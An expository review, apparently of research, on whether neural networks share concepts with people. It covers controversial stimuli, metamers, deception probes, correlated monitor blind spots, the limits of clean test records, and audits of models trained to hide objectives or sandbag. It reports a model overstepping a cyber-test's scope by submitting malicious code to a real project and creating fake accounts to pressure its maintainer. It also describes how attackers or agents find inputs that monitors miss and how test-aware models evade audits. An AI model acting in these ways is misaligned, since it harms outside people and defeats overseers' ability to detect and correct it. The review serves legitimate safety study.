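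The training method can determine whether nearly all pairs of learners agree or almost none do. Shi and colleagues trained many linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA, even in the infinite-data limit. With weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. This result provides little evidence about large language models, but it means that a class of learners defined only by architecture and data may be too broad for a claim about every member to hold.

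### Which reading the scores support

For ordinary networks on ordinary inputs, measured similarity is well above chance, and it is often high between networks trained on the same kind of data. This is a weaker claim than the first line of the table of readings, because it does not establish that average disagreement is small. An image network and a language model that share 13.5% of their neighbours in a small collection, and 0.8% in a large one, differ on most of the fine structure that neighbour overlap measures. A defender of convergence can answer that people mean coarse categories when they talk about concepts, and that two minds can share the concept "car" without agreeing on which of a million cars looks most like a given one. That reply is reasonable for "car" but less convincing for a concept whose boundary depends on fine distinctions.

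The authors still disagree about whether overall shape converges as models grow, whether the trend continues in the newest models, and how much similarity comes from architecture or shared data. Even if these questions were settled in favour of convergence, a claim about every input would need a different kind of evidence. Shi and colleagues describe a condition that guarantees two networks agree on a particular input's k nearest neighbours. Suppose the squared distance from that input to each of the others differs by at most δ between the networks. If the squared distances to its kth and (k + 1)th nearest neighbours in one network differ by more than 2δ, its k nearest neighbours are the same in both. As the collection grows, the distances to neighbours become closer together and this gap shrinks, so the guarantee covers a smaller share of inputs.

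## What searches for disagreement find

Researchers can test a claim that two learners agree on every input by searching for an exception. They have mostly done this with image classifiers, taking networks that agree on ordinary images and using an optimiser to construct images on which the networks differ. One such image refutes the claim, provided that the claim covers inputs of that kind. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the optimiser may have stopped too early or started in the wrong place.

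### Images that divide two networks

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for images that one network confidently reads as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. They scored each candidate image x by

min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) },

where p_A(7|x) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if each network accepts its own digit and rejects the other one. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score. No human judgement can match both networks on an image with a high score, so people's answers will count against at least one of them.

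The first experiment used nine systems for reading handwritten digits. The search found at least 20 high-scoring images for each of the 36 pairs of systems, and 30 people judged 720 of these images along with 100 ordinary digits. When both systems in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly looked meaningless, and people's answers matched neither network's. This result refutes even the "typical learner, every input" reading for these systems, if the inputs include meaningless patterns.

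The system that best predicted people's answers overall models what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model makes the image most likely. But on the ordinary digits alone, it predicted people's answers less well than the standard classifiers did. In a second experiment, with seven classifiers of small photographs, the best system overall was again not the best on ordinary images. So the learner that ranks highest on sampled data may not be the one that best predicts people's answers on selected inputs.

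A controversial image shows only that two networks give different answers. Their hidden representations might still translate into each other if the networks differ only in the last step, from representation to answer.

### Sentences that divide language models

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues applied the method to text. They showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models assigned to the sentences. The models ranged from a table of how often pairs of words occur together to GPT-2.

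On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models tended to favour the same sentence, and even the table of word pairs predicted people's choices quite well. The researchers then picked real sentences on which two models disagreed. A person's choice on such a pair always matches exactly one of the two models, so their accuracies average 50%, but the experiment can still show whether some models do much better than others. GPT-2 and another transformer, RoBERTa, matched people's choices most often, and the table of word pairs matched them least often.

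Replacing words to create artificial sentences made the models disagree more. GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" billions of times as probable as "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. Even so, every model except GPT-2 predicted people's choices on these pairs significantly less accurately than people predict one another's.

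The clearest failures came from pairing a real sentence with an altered version that a model rated at least as probable. People mostly chose the real one, so every model, including GPT-2, matched their choices less than 50% of the time. The design did not guarantee this result. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Golan and colleagues acknowledged that stronger language models might close the gap. Today's models are far stronger, so these failure rates may not apply to them.

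### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues searched inside networks instead of comparing their answers. In colour vision, metamers are lights that look identical to people but have different mixtures of wavelengths. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity as a natural input at some stage of a network, although the two inputs may be very different.

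To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until it produced almost the same activity. Each later stage of these networks depends only on the stage before, so all later stages matched too, including the network's answer. People sorted the metamers into 16 classes. They did well on metamers from early stages but were near chance on those from the latest stages of all ten vision networks, and many of those images looked like noise. Two networks for recognising spoken words gave similar results, as did vision networks trained without labels.

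Metamers bear directly on the disagreement score. Suppose that network A encodes a photograph x and its metamer x′ identically, so a(x) = a(x′). Any translation then gives the same result for both, and by the triangle inequality

D(A,B,x) + D(A,B,x′) ≥ distance between b(x) and b(x′).

If learner B encodes the photograph and the metamer very differently, no translation from A's encoding can be right about both, which makes this stronger evidence than a difference in answers. But real metamers match only approximately in A's encoding, so a translation that magnifies tiny differences could still separate them. And nobody can read a person's b(x), so Feather and colleagues had to infer from people's answers that the two inputs differed for them.

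The researchers also tested each network on the metamers of the others. Like people, the other networks usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network. Across networks and stages, how well other networks recognised a metamer strongly predicted how well people recognised it. An invariance is a kind of difference that a learner ignores. These results suggest that many of the invariances a network doesn't share with people aren't shared with other networks either.

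This is mixed evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It suggests that almost no two of these networks agree on every input. But if the ways each network differs from people are mostly specific to that network, the abstractions the networks share may be closer to the ones people use. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested a version of this idea by making metamers for several networks at once. With a set of convolutional networks, even late-stage metamers were recognisable, as judged by networks' classifications. With standard transformers they were not, so combining networks doesn't always remove the ways they differ from people.

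Adversarial training reduces these invariances. Developers search during training for small changes to an input that would fool the network, then train it to give the right answer anyway. Metamers from networks trained this way were easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though those from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that merely copied its input would pass the metamer test, because it ignores nothing, so passing would not prove much.

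### Whether people have private invariances

People might also ignore differences that other people notice. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because making a metamer requires access to the learner's internal activity. They argue that such private invariances are at least not inevitable, since changes to networks' training and architecture reduced them.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) searched for human metamers directly. They showed a person a photograph and an altered version, each for a fifth of a second, then showed one of the two again and asked which it was. A network supplied the directions of change, and the software used the person's answers to choose the size of each new alteration, to find the point where the person could just tell the images apart.

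People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than to changes in features from its later ones. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches human vision less well at early stages. Feather and colleagues found a poor match at late stages, but they were looking for the opposite kind of mismatch. They looked for differences that people notice but that barely change a network's response, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that change the network's response but that people miss. A network could have the first kind of mismatch at late stages and the second at early ones.

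### Ties that selected inputs break

Selected inputs can also reveal which of several networks best matches human judgments when ordinary inputs cannot. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, such as identifying faces or classifying objects. In the study, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. On randomly generated frontal faces, no network predicted these arrangements significantly better than any other. On pairs chosen to make the networks' predictions differ, some networks did clearly better than others. For example, a network trained to recover the shape, lighting and pose behind an image predicted the arrangements better than two others trained on the same artificial faces.

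Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, did the same with brain scans of people listening to sounds. They compared a standard speech network with an adversarially trained version. For each small region of the auditory cortex, they fitted a linear map from each network's activity to the brain's response, using only natural sounds. The two networks predicted brain activity almost equally well on new natural sounds. They then constructed a single set of sounds for which the two networks' predictions were uncorrelated across the auditory cortex, and played it to six new listeners. The adversarially trained network's predictions remained accurate, while the standard network's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

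Because the linear map stayed fixed, this design comes close to measuring the disagreement score. One network still agreed with the brain on the selected sounds and the other did not, and the results on natural sounds did not indicate which would. The same sounds also worked on listeners who had played no part in their design, so the search required studying the two networks but not each listener.

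### Failures that networks share

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools others. Lukas and colleagues report that transfer is common but often fails between different architectures.

One explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks learn patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict the labels in the training data. Networks trained on similar data would tend to find the same patterns. *Controversial stimuli* gives a hypothetical example in which owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network might then learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces that the camera leaves in the image.

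If two networks both learned to associate professional photography with wild animals, both would label a professional's portrait of a dog as a wild animal. A search for disagreement would miss this error because both networks make it. So even a perfect search that found nothing would establish only that the two networks agree. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence that they converge, but on something that isn't a human concept.

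This is compatible with the finding that invariances are often idiosyncratic, because metamers reveal what a network ignores, while adversarial examples reveal what it responds to. Networks may respond to many of the same invisible patterns and still differ in what they ignore.

Adversarial training discourages reliance on such patterns, and may also make networks more alike. Jones and colleagues argued in 2022 that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture or starting weights. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found a similar effect across networks trained with different learning schemes.

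Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the claim that more robust networks have more similar representations. The claim held on all four similarity measures for ImageNet, the large collection of photographs that Jones and colleagues had used. On two smaller datasets, only one of the four, a version of neighbour overlap, rose significantly with robustness.

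The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced the difference to the last layer, and retraining only this layer made the predictions more alike. They also made images resembling metamers by changing one photograph until a network represented it like a photograph from a different class. On these images, networks agreed more often as robustness increased. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some private invariances without making networks interchangeable.

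### Searching for disagreement between robust networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which four highly robust photograph classifiers disagreed. To get images with object-like shapes, they adjusted the settings of an image generator trained on photographs instead of adjusting pixels. They sought 1,008 images, three for each pair of networks and each combination of two categories, such as lion and race car. Eight runs per combination produced 991 of them, and further runs produced the other 17, so stopping after the first round would have made disagreement look harder to find than it was.

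Sixty people chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image. Their choices matched those of the targeted networks 48.6–51.3% of the time, depending on the network. The majority view of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time.

An average of 50% is again built into the design. But a network that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86%, leaving the other three with about 38% on average. None of the four stood out in this way, so each seems to have its own departures from human judgement. (A finer measure, which took confidence into account, did find a weak match to people for two of the networks.)

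Each network matched people much more often, 65–72% of the time, on images designed to make two of the other networks disagree. Seventeen additional robust networks, not used to make the images, matched people 67.3% of the time on average. They matched one another about as often, 67.2% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. If the networks shared a non-human way of classifying these images, they should have agreed with one another more than with people. Networks that were more robust did not match people more often.

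Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images. Their images lie outside that range, where training does not directly constrain category boundaries. Smoothness guarantees have the same limit.

### Whether such inputs matter in use

One objection is that synthetic inputs never occur in practice. No camera will produce the noise-like images in the digit experiment, so they don't affect an average over real photographs. They may also be an unfair test of shared concepts because, as Reznik and colleagues point out, classifiers learn to tell objects from one another, but not necessarily from meaningless patterns.

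The objection is right about average-case claims, because searches can show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. In Reznik's experiment, people judged the three most divisive images from at least eight runs for each combination, so the scores don't measure error rates on ordinary photographs.

But not every exception is artificial. Language models disagreed on real sentences from Reddit. Guo and colleagues also tested photorealistic faces, and a random sample of these was enough to separate the best network from the other five. Other exceptions are very close to natural inputs. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) found that most of the networks that predict brain responses to images well are highly sensitive to changes too small for people to notice.

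How much the remaining exceptions matter again depends on who chooses the inputs. Someone who benefits from a wrong answer has no reason to use only images a camera would produce. The gap between targeted and untargeted networks roughly indicates how much such a person gains by knowing which network is in use. Reznik's search used only the networks' output probabilities, so keeping a network's internals secret would not have prevented it.

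Reznik's set includes images that all ten people put in the same category, and on each of these at least one of two highly robust networks favoured the other category. Limiting the hypothesis to images that people find clear would be reasonable, but the claim about every input would still fail.

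## Monitoring a model in use

A shared concept can be useful even if learners disagree about some inputs. A monitor, which checks a model for problems while it is in use, requires learners to share only one concept, and often only on the inputs the model receives. To build a monitor, people label examples of a concept such as deception. A probe then learns to predict the labels from the model's internal activity, or a second model predicts them from the text. The monitor scores each new exchange and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

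Monitoring requires much less convergence than the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. The translation only has to go from the model's representation to the human label, so the model's other concepts could all be alien. The model need not use the concept in its decisions. Different models need not resemble each other, because developers can train a new probe for each one. But the concept must be readable in the layers the probe reads, at the time it reads them, on the inputs in use. If the monitor is a second model, the text it reads must contain some evidence of the concept, and the second model must share the concept with people.

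A probe can also miss a concept that a different probe could detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements of five kinds, including logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked on the others, but they almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC on these lies was about 0.55, where AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so the information was there and the narrower probes had learned the wrong direction.

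*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that on harder tasks, the activity for true and false statements stays entangled, and probes trained on easier tasks don't carry over. This failure is more basic than a badly chosen direction, which is only a fault in the probe. Entangled activity is some evidence against convergence, at least if translations must be linear.

### One million exchanges

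Suppose a monitor checks a million exchanges, ten of which are harmful. It detects 95% of harmful exchanges and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will catch 9 or 10 of the harmful exchanges and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. If misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that the monitor misses at least one of the ten harmful exchanges.

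Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. If it sends the exchange to a slower and more expensive check, that check has to read only 1% of the traffic. If it blocks the user, false alarms do much more harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

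A high AUROC can hide this problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents under pressure and found an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%. A monitor with the latter rates would catch about two of the ten harmful exchanges and raise 10,000 false alarms.

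### When an average is enough

All these rates are averages over a reference distribution. They are enough if inputs arrive independently of the monitor's mistakes and a single miss is tolerable. For example, a company might want to know how often its model misleads customers by accident. Customers don't choose questions to get past the monitor, and if the monitor misses 5% of cases, the company can adjust its estimate to account for that. If one miss could be catastrophic, a 40% chance of a miss is too high even when nobody is searching for inputs that the monitor misses.

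The average detection rate stops being informative when someone can reuse inputs that the monitor misses. If all ten harmful exchanges repeat one request that got through before, the monitor may catch none of them, even though it still detects 95% of attacks in the test set. If each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the odds of finding such a request within 14 attempts are slightly better than even. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked action in different ways can also find one, even if it isn't trying to avoid the monitor.

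Closing an account at its first alarm would make this kind of search much harder, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would also lock out many harmless users. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential test of linear probes for deception in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They trained a probe to tell from the model's activity which instruction it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

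The probe then detected quite different behaviour, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test, with AUROCs above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of average scores for whole responses. With the threshold corrected, detection on a dataset of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs, which involve no threshold.

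Tests on more varied data have been less encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. On one dataset, where models are pressured to misstate facts they can otherwise state correctly, the probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These probes could therefore detect something that separated honest from deceptive responses, although a probe trained this way may also learn quirks of its dataset.

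The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that required knowing the test results. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which sort of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

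Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of the activity that transfers. Their probe, trained on role-playing scenarios, had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.87 on three other datasets. They then restricted the probe to 8 to 15 directions on average, chosen from 100 using labelled examples from the new dataset. The restricted probe was still trained only on role-playing, but its AUROC on the hardest dataset rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Most of the directions that the original probe relied on most heavily did not transfer. Someone monitoring for a new kind of deception would have no labelled examples to guide this choice. When a language model instead chose directions from descriptions of what they encode, the AUROC on the hardest dataset rose only to 0.66.

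Cooney and colleagues compared models instructed to lie with 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly passed. For a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, the median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text barely separated them. The probe also did badly when a model was only instructed to hide the user's gender, so training can't fully explain the drop.

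Some of these failures may come from the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise, but such lies may be unusually easy to detect.

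They also distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful alongside other tools, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible but think current methods are far from achieving the strong one. Much routine monitoring requires only that the weak hope be true.

### Attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code with a harmful request somewhere in it. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long ones, probably because averaging dilutes the signal. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 1,000-token request contributes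 only about 0.1% of the average.

Using the highest-scoring token instead avoids dilution, but any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a harmless prompt can then set off a false alarm. One probe of this type missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. The probe that the researchers selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

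A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts, but 1.3% when also trained on long ones. The concept was therefore readable in long prompts, and the first version's failure on them is little evidence against convergence. But a developer who had tested that version only on short attacks, where it missed 10%, would have badly overestimated its accuracy. The bounded-shift inequality does not limit the error here, because prompts of this length had zero probability in the original training data.

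### Wider training data

The most encouraging results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model says something it should know to be false. They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

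In one set of 14 scenarios, the best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a text monitor. However, the researchers set the threshold for this rate using the test data, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. The results weaken the case against a general deception detector, although larger models and more flexible probes may account for some of the improvement over earlier work.

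Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on denials of hidden goals, where the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models. Asking the model directly whether it had lied, and comparing its probabilities of admitting and denying it, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

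One of the eight models had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe detected 94% of its denials to business customers. The probe flagged only 2% of its denials to users of the free service, with whom the model behaved normally, which is no more than it would flag among honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If they are right, changing the threshold would not help, because the concept is absent from the activity the probe reads.

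### Monitors that miss the same things

A natural response to missed attacks is to add a second monitor and raise an alarm if either one fires. If each monitor misses 5% of attacks independently, both will miss only 0.25%. Convergence has a cost here, because monitors that share concepts may also share blind spots. If two monitors have the same miss rate p, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

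P(both miss) = p² + φ × p(1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and φ = 0.39, both monitors miss 2.1% of attacks, more than eight times as many as independence predicts.

That value of φ comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

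effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges this gives about 2.2. However many similar judges one adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

An earlier paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. It measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the real figure is 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5. The paper refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the models' probabilities. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled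 them, after allowing for accuracy, so a monitor may be lenient towards a model like itself.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models again agreed more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, these three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

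Shared errors may partly reflect hard questions or wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, accurate models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Difficulty seems to explain little of the effect, since it accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the accuracy of Kohli's panel and the accuracy expected of independent judges. These studies also don't measure missed deception, so their values of φ are only a rough guide for monitors.

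Extra monitors can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges of product labels together did better than any one of them, though they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's study, however, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

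Monitors that use different evidence may work better together. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the prompts where its output was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to a language model that read the text. The pair had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. This suggests that the two made partly different mistakes.

A developer can directly measure how often two monitors miss the same attacks. Suppose each monitor misses 50 of 1,000 test attacks. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss the same two or three attacks. If the misses had a correlation of 0.39, we would expect about 21. Counting the shared misses gives the right joint rate for attacks like those in the test, but the second monitor adds no protection against someone who has found one of those 21.

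## Auditing a model before it is trusted

A developer who audits a model before anyone relies on it may be looking for a flaw or trying to certify that there are none. These purposes require very different amounts of convergence. An auditor looking for a flaw needs to recognise only one trace of it. Suppose a flaw leaves ten traces in a network's activity, and the auditor has a 30% chance of recognising the concept behind each one. If these chances are independent, the auditor will recognise at least one trace 97% of the time. The search is therefore worthwhile even if concepts only sometimes carry over.

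A certificate that a model has no flaws is a claim about every input in scope. If an auditor must rule out ten kinds of flaw, and has a 90% chance of sharing the concept needed to recognise each kind, the auditor has only a 35% chance of sharing all ten concepts.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and an auditor tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, and for large n it is

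p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 10,000 clean trials the failure rate could still be 0.03%, which is 300 failures in a million uses. A model that fails ten times in a million uses would pass such a test about 90% of the time. As with the rare region of disagreement discussed earlier, getting down to one in a million takes about three million trials, and at that rate a million uses would still have a 63% chance of including a failure.

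The rule assumes nothing about the model, but it does require the trials to be independent. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios run 100 times each, and the scenario decides whether the model fails, there are effectively only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. Shared concepts matter because the auditor must also recognise a failure when it happens. An auditor who notices only half of all failures has to double the bound, to 600 in a million.

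The bound also no longer applies if test inputs differ from real ones. If some kinds of request are up to 20 times as common in use as in the test, the limit rises from 300 to 6,000 failures in a million, by the bounded-shift inequality. If some kinds never appeared in the test, passing it puts no limit on how often the model fails on them. Someone who plants a backdoor can also use cryptography to hide it from any feasible amount of ordinary testing.

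A model that can distinguish tests from real use causes the same problem, even if the inputs look realistic to the auditor. Suppose it always behaves well when it classifies an input as a test, and it classifies 90% of the trials that way. Only the other 1,000 of the 10,000 trials are informative, so the bound rises to 3,000 failures in a million. If it classifies every trial as a test, the clean record provides no bound.

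### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers test audits by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar exercise in 2025 to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Teams that could only talk to the models could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging.

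Games like these need new human players each time, because people can't search for a flaw they already know about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Using all four combinations of training for each behaviour produced 56 models.

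The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It could chat with the target and use one other tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the chat format.

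The agent's success depended heavily on how the target model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On models that had learned from conversations and were trained more strictly against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like a future model with a flaw that nobody planted. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them tends to leave readable traces.

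These success rates are high enough to make an audit useful, but an audit that finds nothing provides little reassurance. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the suspicion should fall only to 4.5% when the audit's success rate is 58%, and to 8% when it is 22.2%. Repeating the audit provides limited further reassurance, because some behaviours are consistently hard to find. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely identified a model's habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

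Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. There is some reason to worry about such false positives. When one tool pushed a target's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, the target often reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

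Tools that read a model's internals generally did worse than the best prompting tools, but two cases suggest that a lack of shared concepts may not be the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often label. In a model biased against AI regulation, the tool found features about AI governance and criticism of government. The agent identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the tool found features about the format of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The concept was readable in both cases, but in the second the agent didn't think of the right hypothesis.

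### What a model answers and what it does

An auditor who finds that a model shares a concept may still be wrong about how the model will act. In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the test had real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

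*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

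After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. This gap between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the seven models.

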